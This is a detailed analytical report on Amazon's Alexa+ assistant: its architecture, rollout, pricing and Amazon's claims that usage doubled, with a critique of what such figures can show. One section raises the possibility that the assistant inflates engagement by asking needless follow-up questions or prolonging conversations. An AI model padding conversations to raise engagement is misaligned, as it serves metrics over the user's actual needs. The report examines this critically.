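# Alexa+ After Its US Launch: How Much People Use It and What They Think of It

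## What Alexa+ is and how it reached US users

Alexa+ is the current version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, rebuilt to run on large language models. These are AI systems trained on text that produce replies word by word and can choose which software tools to call. Amazon announced Alexa+ on 26 February 2025, ran a trial programme for most of a year, and opened it to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026. On most devices it replaces the original Alexa, which launched in 2014.

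In its launch notice, Amazon (2026) reported that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the original Alexa. Many reviewers and owners complained of slow replies, failed commands and features that had changed or disappeared. Both the figure and the complaints are easier to judge if we know what people used the original Alexa for and how Amazon changed the way the assistant carries out spoken requests.

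### What people used the original Alexa for

Amazon launched Alexa in November 2014 in the Echo, a smart speaker that can pick up a voice from across a room. It later released the Echo Show, which has a screen, and added Alexa to its tablets and Fire TV streaming devices. Amazon says customers have bought more than 600 million Alexa devices worldwide. That total no doubt includes some devices that are no longer in use, and it doesn't show how many people or American households have one.

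*Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), by Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan and colleagues at Mozilla and Yahoo, draws on the logs of 82 Alexa users, who gave 193,665 commands between May 2015 and August 2017. On days when people used Alexa, they gave it 18.2 commands on average. The most common commands were for music, followed by spoken searches and then smart-home devices, which accounted for about 17% of commands. Mozilla reported that most of the smart-home commands turned lights on or off. The original Alexa had reliability problems too, since about 11% of its log entries were requests it had failed to interpret or household talk it had mistaken for a command.

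Timers and weather show up more clearly when researchers ask owners directly. In a 2017 NPR and Edison Research survey of 800 smart-speaker owners, summarised by MarketingProfs, 91% said they played music on the device, 90% checked the weather, 88% asked general questions and 84% set timers or alarms. Half said they regularly used it for six or more tasks. Amazon's internal documents, which Bloomberg obtained in 2021, show narrower use. According to Tech Monitor, most owners used three voice functions (music, timers and lights), and most discovered half the features they would ever use within three hours of switching the device on. Amazon disputed the report's suggestion that Alexa's growth was slowing. The documents are probably the better guide to an ordinary household, because they presumably drew on the behaviour of owners at large, while the survey recorded what fairly early buyers said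 about themselves. In such a household, a new assistant has to handle basic tasks like turning on the lights before its other features will matter much.

### How each assistant turns on the kitchen light

The first stages are the same in both designs. A small program on the speaker monitors sound for the wake word, usually "Alexa". When it detects a match, the device starts streaming audio to Amazon's data centres. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, a more powerful program there checks for the wake word again and ends the stream if it finds none. Speech recognition then turns the audio into text.

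The original Alexa then matched the request to a skill, a small program that connects Alexa to one service or one maker's products. Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head scientist for Alexa, described the steps in an interview that Amazon published. Software converted the text into a structured statement of what the speaker wanted, in this case the action "turn on" and the target "kitchen light". It combined that statement with context, such as which device had picked up the request and who was speaking, and selected the skill most likely to handle the request.

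For smart-home skills, Amazon wrote the list of accepted phrases itself. The list in Amazon's *Tutorial* for developers includes "Alexa, turn on the light". When a customer says a phrase on the list, Alexa sends the skill a directive, which is a message in a fixed format. According to Amazon's smart-home documentation, the directive contains the name of the operation, an identifier for the lamp that the customer named "kitchen light", and data that authenticates the customer. The skill passes the instruction to the lamp maker's servers, which switch the lamp on. Alexa then receives a message confirming success and tells the customer in a synthesised voice.

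This chain was predictable because it turned a recognised phrase into the same command every time, but it could do nothing with a phrase it didn't recognise. Brad, one of the users Ammari's team interviewed, complained that telling his kitchen speaker to "turn the light off" did nothing, and that he had to say "turn the kitchen light off". Skills required even stricter wording. In All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), Amazon's chief technology officer recalled that developers had to anticipate exact phrases and keep long lists of them, while customers had to remember the formula for calling up each skill by name.

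Alexa+ replaces the matching with a language model. Amazon's announcement (2025) introduced the term "experts" for groups of systems, instructions and APIs that each carry out one kind of task. An API is a defined set of commands that one program uses to operate another. In a December 2025 talk at re:Invent, Amazon's cloud-computing conference, Luu Tran, an engineer who worked on Alexa+, described how the model uses these experts. A machine-made transcript of the talk is available in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

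Alexa+ handles the kitchen light request roughly as follows. The system gives the model the customer's words and background it has already fetched, including a list of the household's lights. The model picks the expert for smart-home devices, chooses one of that expert's commands, and fills in the details it needs, above all which lamp. The system then makes the call. After that, the request follows the same path as before. Amazon tells developers that their add-on (its newer name for a smart-home skill) will receive a "TurnOn" directive and should report back the state of the bulb. Alexa+ then composes a reply.

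A language model lets Alexa+ understand a wider range of wording. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI, gave the example of a person who remarks that it looks dark in here. A model can connect that remark with the lamps even if it isn't on a list of phrases. Rupanagudi said a model can also get the same request wrong, reasoning at length and then trying to switch on a lamp that does not exist in the home. The model can also string several calls together. In an example from Amazon, a user asks Alexa+ to book a lunch table and tell a friend, and it makes the reservation and sends a text message. If a business has no suitable API, Alexa+ can operate the company's website as a person would.

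Tran acknowledged that this flexibility creates more room for error, because the model can get each choice wrong and the errors compound. As an illustration (Tran gave no error rates), if a request needs four choices and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all four right only about 96% of the time. The first choice matters most, since a request that goes to the wrong expert is very hard to correct later. The engineers also found that fixes in one area caused problems in another. The model needs the list of lights for a lighting request, but including that list during a music request made it less accurate.

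The next problem was speed. Tran said language models take "orders of magnitude" longer to produce text than to read it, but customers expect a light to turn on almost immediately. The team therefore turned off step-by-step written reasoning, which can make models more accurate. It merged small commands into larger ones so that a request needed fewer passes through the model. Tran called this by far the most effective measure. The team also ran a fast model alongside a more accurate one and began acting on the fast model's guess, dropping it if the more accurate model gave a different answer. This is safe only for actions that do no harm if the guess is wrong.

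Alexa+ also has to be consistent. A language model can respond differently to the same words on different days, and Tran accepted that this is not good enough for lights, which have "got to work all the time". Some requests, such as "Alexa, stop", skip the language model. Tran said a large model would be overkill for that, and the system has many smaller, conventional models for such requests. Tran's lighting examples, however, did involve the language model. All of this is Amazon's own description of its engineering aims. It explains why Alexa+ might reply slowly or misdirect a command, but not how often either happens in people's homes.

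Amazon names two families of models behind Alexa+: its own Nova, and Claude, from the AI company Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested $8 billion. Both run on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting out AI models, and a routing system sends each request to the model that seems to suit it best. Amazon has not disclosed which model handles a request such as turning on the kitchen light. In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, called the system "model agnostic" but did not elaborate. The trade magazine Chain Store Age put the number of language models at more than 70, but this figure warrants some caution because the magazine gave no breakdown.

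### From the announcement to general release

Amazon first showed an Alexa based on a language model in September 2023. It used a single custom-built model that former employees later told *Fortune* was well short of the state of the art. After delays, Amazon presented Alexa+ in New York on 26 February 2025. By then it had switched to the mix of models described above, according to Goldman's report from the event, *Amazon's new AI-powered Alexa is finally here* (2025). The price was already set at about $20 a month, or nothing for members of Prime, Amazon's paid delivery and streaming membership.

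Early Access, the trial programme, began at the end of March 2025. On 31 March Amazon confirmed to GeekWire that it was letting in "a small number of customers" and hoped to reach millions in May. People got in by joining a waiting list or buying one of the newer Echo devices, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). By January 2026 the programme had grown to tens of millions of customers. At CES, the Las Vegas electronics show, Amazon announced that all of them would get Alexa.com, a website where they could type to the assistant. Amazon had promised the site at the New York event almost a year earlier, and other features also came late.

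General release followed on 4 February 2026. Prime members got unlimited use on compatible devices, on the website and in the phone app, for their whole household at no extra charge. People without Prime could buy the same access for $19.99 a month, or use a free text chat on the website and in the app up to a limit that Amazon did not specify in its launch notice. The free chat did not work on Echo speakers, so using Alexa+ on one required either Prime or the subscription.

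Subscribing to Alexa+ alone costs more than joining Prime, which includes it. Amazon set Prime at $14.99 a month or $139 a year in 2022, as reported in WRVO's *Amazon raises price of annual Prime membership to $139* (2022), and the yearly price was still $139 when Alexa+ launched. Alexa+ alone costs $19.99 a month, or $239.88 over a year. An annual Prime membership costs $100.88 less and also includes delivery and video benefits. Even paid monthly, Prime is five dollars cheaper. Hardly anyone has a financial reason to buy the separate subscription, and GeekWire interpreted the $19.99 price mainly as a way to put a market value on what Prime members receive for free.

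In practice, Alexa+ is a Prime benefit with a nominal price. Its potential audience was very large from the first day (GeekWire cited an outside estimate of more than 200 million individual Prime members in the US), and almost none of those people had to decide whether the assistant was worth paying for. The number of Alexa+ users is therefore weak evidence of how much they would pay for it.

On 19 August 2026, Amazon loosened the terms again by letting US owners of compatible Fire TV devices use Alexa+ on their televisions without Prime or a subscription, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free on Fire TV* (2026). Amazon upgraded eligible devices automatically. The offer covers current Fire TV Sticks, the Fire TV Cube, Amazon's Ember televisions and some sets from makers such as Hisense and Panasonic. Users still need Prime or the $19.99 plan for routines (saved sets of smart-home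 actions triggered by a phrase, a time or a sensor) and for Alexa+ on an Echo in the same house.

In the autumn, Amazon also introduced tablets in three sizes with Alexa+ built in, starting at $229 (Keith, 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*). The Prime arrangement had not changed by 20 October, when *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) described it.

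Some older devices cannot run Alexa+. Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices* lists as incompatible the first two generations of the Echo and the Echo Show, the first Echo Dot and Echo Spot, the portable Amazon Tap, the Fire 7 tablet, and televisions and tablets on old versions of Amazon's operating system. BGR's *Every Amazon Echo Speaker Compatible With Alexa+* does not exclude the second-generation Echo, but Amazon's own list is safer to follow. Incompatible devices keep the original Alexa even when their account has Alexa+, so a household can have both assistants on different devices.

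## What Amazon says about how much people use it

### The February statement and how Amazon reworded it

The claim that use has doubled comes from Amazon's post of 4 February 2026 announcing that Alexa+ was available across the US. Neowin's *Amazon takes on ChatGPT as Alexa+ rolls out to all U.S. users*, published the same day, quotes part of that post and attributes it to Rausch. A passage on customers' habits ends, "overall, customers are interacting with Alexa+ more than twice as much". Amazon didn't say in that passage what unit it used or what it was comparing against.

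Cassinelli's *Amazon Alexa+ AI assistant now available free for Prime members* quotes the passage verbatim. In it, Amazon reported that customers had moved from formulaic requests to more complex ones. It said they were streaming more music, discussing the artists Alexa recommended, settling dinner-table arguments and talking about the news. Some continued a conversation over several days, which is possible because Alexa+ can remember earlier exchanges. Amazon gave no figures for any of these habits.

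Amazon later rewrote the passage. In the version dated 1 September 2026, Amazon still says that customers interact with Alexa+ "more than twice as much overall", but no longer says that they stream more music. It now lists conversations that span days as something customers can have, whereas in February it reported that customers were having them. In a note at the top of the page, Amazon attributes the update to a better description of the price tiers and doesn't mention the usage claims. The removal of the music line is probably not a retraction, because two Amazon executives repeated the claim in the spring and gave a figure for it.

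The rewrite also changed the context of the claim that conversations had doubled. In February, the claim ended a sentence about people using Alexa+ in more places, including the phone app and the Alexa.com website, so "overall" seems to have covered typed chats as well as speech. In the newer version, it follows a remark about customers making more complex requests. If typed chats count, some of the increase could come from the website, since the original Alexa had no equivalent. But website chats can't explain much of the increase, because Amazon was already reporting "twice the conversations" in January, in the same post that announced the website for everyone in Early Access.

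Rausch told GeekWire on launch day that Early Access customers had conversed with Alexa+ two to three times more than with the original Alexa, and that engagement was growing from week to week, with no sign of tapering off once the novelty wore off. The February figures therefore describe people in the trial programme, many of whom had asked to join, not the much larger public that got access that day.

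### The figures from January to August 2026

Amazon executives gave more numbers over the following months. Moz Thomas, who directs Prime benefits worldwide, spoke to the trade publication Modern Retail for its *Marketplace Briefing* (2026). Rausch gave another interview around the British launch, some time between February and the end of April, for TechRadar's *Alexa+ is 'just more delightful,' says Amazon's VP of Alexa and Echo*. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave investors the fullest set of numbers on 29 April (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Retail Dive (2026) reported one more figure from the July earnings call, and PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site, covered the figures Amazon released when it made Alexa+ free on Fire TV in August.

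| Date | Source | What was counted, and the change | Comparison stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Amazon, post on Alexa.com | Conversations: twice as many. Purchases: three times. Recipe requests: five times | None |
| 4 February | Amazon's launch post, copied by Cassinelli | Interacting: more than twice as much. Music streaming: "more", no number | None in the passage |
| 4 February | Rausch, in GeekWire | Conversing: two to three times | Original Alexa, based on Early Access |
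| 19 March | Thomas, in Modern Retail | Talking: two times. Purchases on devices: three times. Use for recipes: five times | "Previously" for talking; original Alexa for the other two |
| February to April | Rausch, in TechRadar | Engagement: two to three times. Music streaming time: up 25% | Original Alexa; for music, the change when a customer turns on Alexa+ |
| 29 April | Jassy, in MarketBeat | Talking: twice as much. Purchases on devices: three times. Music streaming: up 25%. Smart-home use: up 50% | Original Alexa |
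| 2026, by 22 June | Amazon, post on the new Fire TV design | Talking: more than 2.5 times | Original Alexa; unclear whether on televisions only |
| 30 July | Jassy's call, in Retail Dive | Joining Prime: nearly 25% higher rate among shoppers who try Alexa+ | Not spelled out; presumably shoppers who don't try it |
| 19 August | Amazon and PPC Land | Conversations on Fire TV: nearly twice as many. Choosing the top recommendation: over 40% more often | Original Alexa on Fire TV |

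Amazon's wording is loose. Jassy said customers were completing purchases "three times more", which strictly means four times as many. The January post has "three times the purchases", so Amazon almost certainly means three times as many, and the table follows that reading throughout. The unit is less clear, because Amazon uses conversations, interactions, talking and engagement interchangeably and defines none of them in these statements. Setting a timer and then adding two minutes to it could count as one conversation or two interactions.

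Jassy's figures compare Alexa+ with the original Alexa, whereas most growth rates on an earnings call are year over year. It is unclear whether the figures cover only the United States, because Jassy gave them right after announcing that Early Access had reached millions more Prime members in Mexico, Britain, Italy and Spain. Amazon's written results from the same day (Amazon, 2026) mention that expansion and some new Alexa+ features, but their list of highlights includes none of the usage figures.

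Amazon's figure for how much more customers talk to Alexa+ has hardly changed since January. It was twice as much in January, more than twice in February, and twice again in March and April. Rausch's "two to three times" and the 2.5 in the Fire TV post are higher. A steady figure is hard to reconcile with rapid weekly growth. Thomas, like Rausch before, told Modern Retail that interactions were still rising when a plateau would be normal. Neither gave a weekly rate, but if each customer's use had grown by 2% a week, a doubling in early January would have become about 2.7 times by the end of April, and Jassy would probably not have rounded that down to twice. Either the weekly growth per customer was small, or much of the growth came from new customers, whose lighter use could also have held the average down.

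Amazon has been even vaguer about how many people use Alexa+. In March Thomas said "tens of millions" of Prime members were using it, the same phrase as in January, and that the number was growing every week. That could mean anywhere from 20 million to 90 million people, or from a tenth to nearly half of the estimated 200 million or more Prime members in the United States. Thomas didn't say how often a person had to use Alexa+ to be counted. Thomas expected every active Prime member to use it in some form eventually.

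Amazon published the two Fire TV figures from August on the day it began upgrading viewers without Prime, so they describe people who already had Alexa+ on their televisions. The rise of more than 40% is in how often people pick the first title the assistant recommends. As PPC Land pointed out, it doesn't mean that 40% of viewers pick it. If viewers used to choose the top suggestion in 10% of searches, they would now choose it in just over 14%, and if they used to choose it in half, they would now choose it in over 70%. Amazon didn't disclose the starting rate or the period it measured.

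### Conversations doubled, but music streaming rose by a quarter

Jassy's April figures are the most useful because they cover four activities. He said people talk to Alexa+ twice as often as they did to the original Alexa, stream 25% more music, use their smart-home devices 50% more and make three times as many purchases through an Echo.

The gap comes partly from what Amazon is counting. Rausch told TechRadar that the 25% refers to streaming time. A request for jazz that takes a few seconds can start three hours of music, so a household can ask for music far more often, or discuss it at length, without playing much more of it. Listening time also has a natural limit. Rausch was surprised that it had grown at all and joked, "It's not like customers have 25% more time!" Talking has no comparable limit, and every follow-up question or repeat of a failed request can add to the count.

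These differences matter because music and smart-home control were among the main uses of the original Alexa. Suppose the imaginary household had the same mix of requests as the people whose logs Ammari's team studied, with 17 of its 100 weekly requests going to lights and other devices. A 50% rise in those would add eight or nine. The other 90 or so extra requests would have to come from music, questions, recipes, shopping and longer chats. The old logs are a rough guide at best, but most of the doubling probably comes from uses other than smart-home control.

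That fits Rausch's explanation that new features, such as booking a ride or reserving a table for lunch, had raised engagement. It also fits what Thomas told Modern Retail about how use differs between the website and Echo devices. Thomas said most customers on the website were having "rich conversations", such as brainstorming, weighing up personal decisions or generating text. Echo users did some of this too, but made more quick, practical requests, such as asking for a recipe substitution, ordering household essentials or playing music. Thomas declined to say where use was strongest, so it's unclear how much of the doubling happened on Echo speakers.

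Purchases tripled and recipe requests grew fivefold, the largest increases. Amazon hasn't said how common either was before, and a rare activity can triple and still take up little of anyone's day. The music increase is smaller, but it is probably a better sign of whether people use Alexa+ more for the things they bought an Echo to do.

### The 76% figure

Rausch also told GeekWire that, according to Amazon's internal data, 76% of what customers do with Alexa+ isn't available in any other AI. Rausch's examples were controlling smart-home devices, managing a family calendar, discovering music and booking reservations. Rausch also cited the thousands of devices and services that Amazon has connected to Alexa over a decade.

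This is a share of use, not of features, and most likely means that about three in every four requests were for things Amazon judged no rival could do. Rausch didn't say whether Amazon had counted requests, conversations or time. The figure depends heavily on what Amazon accepted as "any other AI". A chatbot in a web browser usually can't switch on a lamp, but Google's assistant has controlled lights and played music for years, so including it on equal terms would presumably have produced a lower figure. Amazon may instead have counted a task as unique whenever the task relied on one of Amazon's own connections, for instance to a Ring camera or an Amazon Music account.

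The 76% figure is more informative about what people do with Alexa+ than about its rivals. If most requests involve the home, the calendar or music, no more than about a quarter are general questions of the kind people also ask ChatGPT. The launch post gave more space to deep conversations and complex topics, but it also acknowledged that customers "continue to rely on Alexa as they always did". Both can be true if customers have added conversation to their old habits, in which case the 76% would suggest that those habits, with some newer household tasks, still make up most of the use.

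### Alexa for Shopping is a separate count

Amazon's largest Alexa numbers in 2026 are for Alexa for Shopping, a separate product from Alexa+ that works inside Amazon's online store. It replaced Rufus, an earlier shopping assistant, in May 2026, and people can use it without owning an Echo or speaking to Alexa+. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion*, Amazon built it by combining Rufus with Alexa+. It recommends and compares products, shows price histories, and can buy an item automatically when the price falls to a level the customer has set.

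On the July earnings call, Jassy said more than 350 million shoppers had used Alexa for Shopping over the previous 12 months, Retail Dive reported. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the number had passed 400 million by the next results, at the end of October. That is more than the US population, so the count must include shoppers in other countries.

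More than half of each 12-month period fell before May, while the assistant was still called Rufus, so the totals of 350 million and 400 million almost certainly include people who used it under that name. PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%* reported that Rufus had 250 million active customers in the autumn of 2025, and the two totals look like later points in the same series. They also count anyone who used the assistant in a year, so a shopper who asked one question counts the same as one who uses it every day.

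Amazon's growth rates for Rufus, later renamed Alexa for Shopping, describe use of the shopping assistant and are not evidence that people talk to their Echo speakers more. In April, before the name change, Jassy told investors that engagement with Rufus had risen by nearly 400% in a year and monthly active users by more than 115%. He gave separate figures for Alexa+, including the doubling in how much people talk to it. In October, Amazon reported that interactions with Alexa for Shopping had grown 570% in a year, to almost seven times their earlier level.

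Amazon also reports that American users of the shopping assistant spend more per order than other customers, 40% more in July and 50% more in October. Each figure compares two groups of shoppers at one time, and people planning a large purchase may be more likely to ask for advice. The tripled purchases in the table are a separate measure, which Jassy and Thomas described as purchases customers completed on devices with Alexa+. Both spoke before Amazon merged the two shopping tools, so any later figure for shopping "with Alexa" could include either product.

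### Outside measurements

All the Alexa+ usage figures above come from Amazon. News reports of the earnings calls repeat Jassy's statements without checking them, and PPC Land noted that the August figures came without independent verification.

The outside numbers that journalists have cited alongside Amazon's aren't evidence for or against the doubling. Consumer Intelligence Research Partners' estimate of 200 million Prime members counts people who could have Alexa+, whether or not they had ever used it. Retail Dive cites an April survey by the Harris Poll and the marketing company Quad, in which 62% of Gen Z and millennial consumers said they preferred to shop with AI tools. The survey measured a stated preference about AI shopping in general, not how often people talk to Alexa+.

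Before Alexa+ existed, Ammari's team found that people gave smart speakers an average of 18.2 commands per day of use. Doubling that to about 36 would not give a reliable estimate of current use, because the average is almost ten years old and Amazon may be counting conversations instead of commands. To check Amazon's claim that use has doubled, a researcher would need similar logs from the same households before and after the move to Alexa+, with requests on the speaker counted separately from chats in the app and on the website.

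## What a doubling of use can and cannot show

Amazon says people use Alexa+ twice as much, but use could double for reasons unrelated to how well the assistant works. To judge the claim, we need to know what Amazon counted as use, whose use it counted, what it compared that use with, and over what period.

### What Amazon has disclosed

Amazon has been clearest about the baseline for its comparison, which its executives have repeatedly said is the original Alexa. That could still mean either each customer's own earlier use or the average for everyone on the original Alexa. Two statements seem to describe the same people before and after the change. In August, Amazon reported that conversations on Fire TV had nearly doubled, comparing what customers do now with what "they did with the original Alexa", and Rausch told TechRadar that music streaming time rises by 25% "when a customer turns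 on Alexa+". But these statements come from a marketing post and an interview, and neither explains a method.

The doubling is probably in average use per customer, since total use would have grown far more than twofold as the programme expanded to tens of millions of people. The February figures came from Early Access, but Amazon didn't say whether the average included customers who tried Alexa+ once and lost interest. Its launch post describes this use only as "interacting" (Amazon, 2026), and Amazon has never stated the period measured.

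A company can give these details and still keep its commercial numbers private. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper about a system that answers questions about sports data, omits all absolute values but defines its main measure, the average number of questions per unique user. It compares 30 days in July 2026 with the old version to 30 days in October with the new one, and questions per user rose to 1.36 times the earlier level. The dates let readers spot a possible flaw, since sports fans may have more to ask about in October than in July, but Amazon's figure doesn't allow that kind of check.

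The unit matters all the more because Amazon rebuilt the system that does the counting. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a case at Microsoft in which engineers added code that slightly slowed the response to a click on a search result. Recorded clicks rose because the delay gave web browsers more time to send the message that logged each click, so fewer records were lost. The original Alexa and Alexa+ may also log the same behaviour differently. For example, Alexa+ can keep listening after it replies, and Amazon could count the next question as part of the same conversation or as a new one. There is no sign that Amazon made a mistake, but without a definition nobody outside the company can rule one out.

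### How failed requests add to the count

Recorded use can almost double without a household getting any more done, if its requests fail more often. Suppose a household wants 100 things done and repeats each request until it works. If each attempt has a 95% chance of success, the household makes 100 first attempts, about five second attempts and very few after that, for a total of about 105. If the chance is 50%, it makes 100 first attempts, about 50 second attempts, 25 third attempts and so on, for a total of about 200. The average number of attempts per task is 1 divided by the success rate.

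This is an illustration, not an estimate, and it uses 50% because that rate gives two attempts per task. It also assumes that people keep trying until they succeed, though in practice some give up.

*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and Huang, 2024) measured how often people retry after an error. The researchers put Echo Dots running the original Alexa in the homes of 15 older adults for four weeks, each with a recorder that captured every exchange and the ten seconds after it. They found 346 distinct errors, counting an error and any failed retries that followed as one. Participants did not retry after 108 of them. They retried after the other 238, and the first retry fixed 107. When the first retry failed, they gave up on 43 errors and kept trying on 88. Altogether they made 446 retries, about 1.3 per error, and eventually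 fixed 160 of the errors (46%).

With those rates, at 50% success on the first attempt, 50 failures lead to about 64 retries, for a total of 164 requests. At 95% success, the total is 106. So when first-attempt success falls from 95% to 50%, requests rise by about 55%, while completed tasks fall from 97 to 73. Someone who looked only at the number of requests would see strong growth, even though the assistant completed a quarter fewer tasks.

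By the same arithmetic, retries alone could double use only if success on the first attempt fell from 95% to about 12%, assuming the same mix of persistence and giving up. Few people would keep using an assistant that failed that often. The fifteen older adults are not representative of Alexa owners, and younger people may be more or less persistent. Still, retries probably account for at most part of the increase.

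Retries could even make the increase look too small. The original Alexa failed on about 20% of functional requests in these homes, such as timers and reminders, and 44% of questions seeking information, so its usage logs already contained many retries. If Alexa+ understands people better, some of those retries disappear, and the number of completed tasks has grown by more than the number of requests. When Mahmood and colleagues added ChatGPT to the speakers as an Alexa skill, a smaller share of questions went wrong than with the original Alexa, but only four participants used the skill.

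### The Bing experiment

An experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, shows that a worse product can increase use. The experiment randomly assigned users to one of two versions, so any difference in behaviour should come from the version they saw. A bug made one version return very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

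People had to search more to find what they wanted. They also clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant compared with the results around them. Bing's count of distinct searches treats consecutive identical searches within half an hour as one, so the increase came from people rewording their searches or trying new ones. If Amazon counts every repeated command, its measure is more easily inflated by poor results than Bing's was.

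The paper doesn't give the number of people affected or how long the bug lasted. It is good evidence that poor results increase searching, but weaker evidence of how much, and even very poor results produced far less than a doubling. Repeating a search is also easier than repeating a command to a lamp across the room, and a person who gives up on Alexa can use the light switch.

The paper's breakdown of the search total is its most useful part for Alexa+. Monthly searches equal users times sessions per user times searches per session. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Kohavi and colleagues want sessions per user to rise, because satisfied people come back. Searches per session are ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people have to work harder to finish a task and a fall may mean that they have given up.

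A household that turns to Alexa nine times a day, with two requests each time, makes 18 requests a day. It could reach 36 by turning to Alexa 18 times, or by making four requests on each of the nine occasions. More occasions would be a good sign, but more requests per occasion could come from an enjoyable chat about a jazz album or from repeated attempts to turn on the right lamp. When Amazon reports twice the "conversations", it may mean twice the occasions, but "talking" and "interacting" could refer to either kind of increase.

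Microsoft still took revenue and use into account. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter from Kohavi's later book on experiments, describes a criterion for success at Bing that weighs revenue against measures of the user's experience, including sessions per user. Amazon could report something similar for Alexa+ without revealing how many requests it handles.

### Questions that Alexa+ asks

An assistant can also raise the count by asking questions, since each answer could count as another interaction. In TechRadar's *Enough chit-chat*, Rausch acknowledged that Alexa often asks follow-ups but denied that Amazon designs it to drive engagement for its own sake. Alexa+ also asks "Is that for me?" when it can't tell whether someone is addressing it, according to Perez's (2026) TechCrunch article, *Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, is now available to everyone in the U.S*. TechRadar's *Alexa+ is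 now available for free to everyone in the US* suggested that Alexa+ talking too much might explain the higher engagement, but longer replies would directly raise the figure only if Amazon were counting minutes.

Research on AI companions gives a rough idea of how much follow-up questions could increase use. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), users replied within an hour to 96 of 428 unprompted remarks from a companion, or 22%. If Alexa+ ended every reply with a question and people answered at that rate, they would speak to it just under 30% more often. The response rate could well be higher, because a question that comes straight after an answer is harder to ignore than an unprompted remark. But Alexa+ doesn't ask a question every time, and customers can turn off the setting that keeps it listening.

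Some of these questions are useful. In the study of older adults, users were more likely to recover from an error when Alexa asked for clarification, which it did in fewer than 5% of cases. Participants in *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (2026) praised a learning tool's follow-up questions, and one said that the more they used it, the more they wanted to chat. But in *Substance over Style* (2025), which tested several AI coaches, users ranked the one that mainly asked questions last, with a win rate of 3.22%.

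*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) offers a sensible test for separating the two. It faults an assistant for prolonging a conversation beyond what the user asked for, such as by holding back information to tease a later answer. By that standard, an assistant can ask which lamp a customer means, but probably shouldn't offer a fun fact about lamps after turning one on. Both would add to the count if the customer answered.

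### Keen users and the choice of baseline

Many of the people counted in the February figures had asked for Alexa+. Suppose the average household made 50 requests a week to the original Alexa, while a group of enthusiasts made 100. If the enthusiasts join Early Access and still make 100, they will use the assistant twice as much as the average household on the original Alexa, even though their own use hasn't changed.

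The choice of baseline also matters when use does rise. If the enthusiasts went from 100 requests to 125, they would be making 2.5 times as many as the average household's 50, but only 1.25 times as many as they made before. Amazon's wording suggests that it compared customers with their own past use, at least for music and Fire TV. Perez, too, reported that music streams increased by 25% "after customers upgraded". It is therefore unlikely that Alexa+ changed nothing and that self-selection explains the whole difference.

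Milder forms could remain. People who wanted a conversational assistant may have increased their use more than others would. Some got into Early Access by buying a new Echo, and an extra speaker in another room might have raised their use even with the original Alexa. The average could also rise if dissatisfied customers left, but that effect looks small, since Rausch told Perez that the share who switched back was in the low single digits. Even if 4% of customers had stopped using Alexa+ completely, dropping them from the calculation would raise the average by only about 4%. A larger group may have kept Alexa+ but talked to it less, and whether the average includes them depends on how Amazon defines a customer.

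Amazon had a good way to test this, because millions of people asked for access and it let them in gradually. It could have compared customers who had access with those still waiting, since both groups were keen enough to sign up, but it has published no such comparison. If Amazon chose whom to admit partly at random, the comparison would have been close to an experiment.

The general launch brought in people who had never joined a waiting list. If the doubling had depended on enthusiasts, it should have shrunk as these newcomers arrived. Instead, Amazon gave similar ratios in March and April. On 28 October, Amazon (2026) announced that people using "the new Alexa experiences" were talking to Alexa two to three times more. These figures count against self-selection as the explanation for the doubling, provided Amazon took new measurements for the later groups.

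There is some reason to doubt that Amazon recalculated its figures. In January, Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* (2026) put the increase in smart-home use at more than 50%, and Jassy gave 50% in April. After the launch, executives also repeated the earlier figures for music and, in Modern Retail (2026), for recipe requests. If Amazon had recalculated them all for a changing group of customers, at least one would probably have changed. Executives were more likely still quoting results from Early Access.

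Another problem with the October statement is that its "hundreds of millions" of customers almost certainly include users of Alexa for Shopping, who had passed 400 million by then. The August figure for Fire TV is better evidence that the increase lasted, because it covers a single type of device and probably came from a separate calculation. It was nearly twice the earlier level, lower than the 2.5 times in Amazon's earlier Fire TV post.

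### Whether the novelty wears off

Kohavi and colleagues describe a novelty effect in which users click all over a new feature, then lose interest if it isn't useful. Something like this happened with Alexa+. According to TechRadar, Rausch said that much of the dialogue involved discovery, including customers asking Alexa about its new capabilities. Most people will ask such questions far more often in their first month than in their tenth.

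In a growing programme, newcomers can keep average use high for a long time. Suppose customers make three times as many requests in their first month with Alexa+ as they did before, and 1.5 times as many afterwards. Average use is double the earlier level when a third of customers are in their first month, and 1.65 times that level when a tenth are.

Amazon responds by citing the week-by-week growth that Rausch described to GeekWire. That growth is strong evidence against a novelty effect if each customer's use kept rising, but not if new members pushed up the total while existing ones lost interest. Amazon could show which happened by publishing the average use, for each month since they joined, of everyone who joined in, say, June 2025.

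Microsoft's experience with online experiments mostly suggests that the doubling was more than a novelty effect. Kohavi and colleagues found that true novelty effects were rare, that most apparent trends in the first days of an experiment were statistical noise, and that results usually settled within a week. One of their clearest cases of novelty, a Hotmail link that opened in a new tab, still had a positive long-term effect. A talking assistant offers more to explore than a link, so its novelty might last longer. But Early Access had been running for about ten months by the general launch, and curiosity alone is unlikely to have kept its first members talking twice as much for that long.

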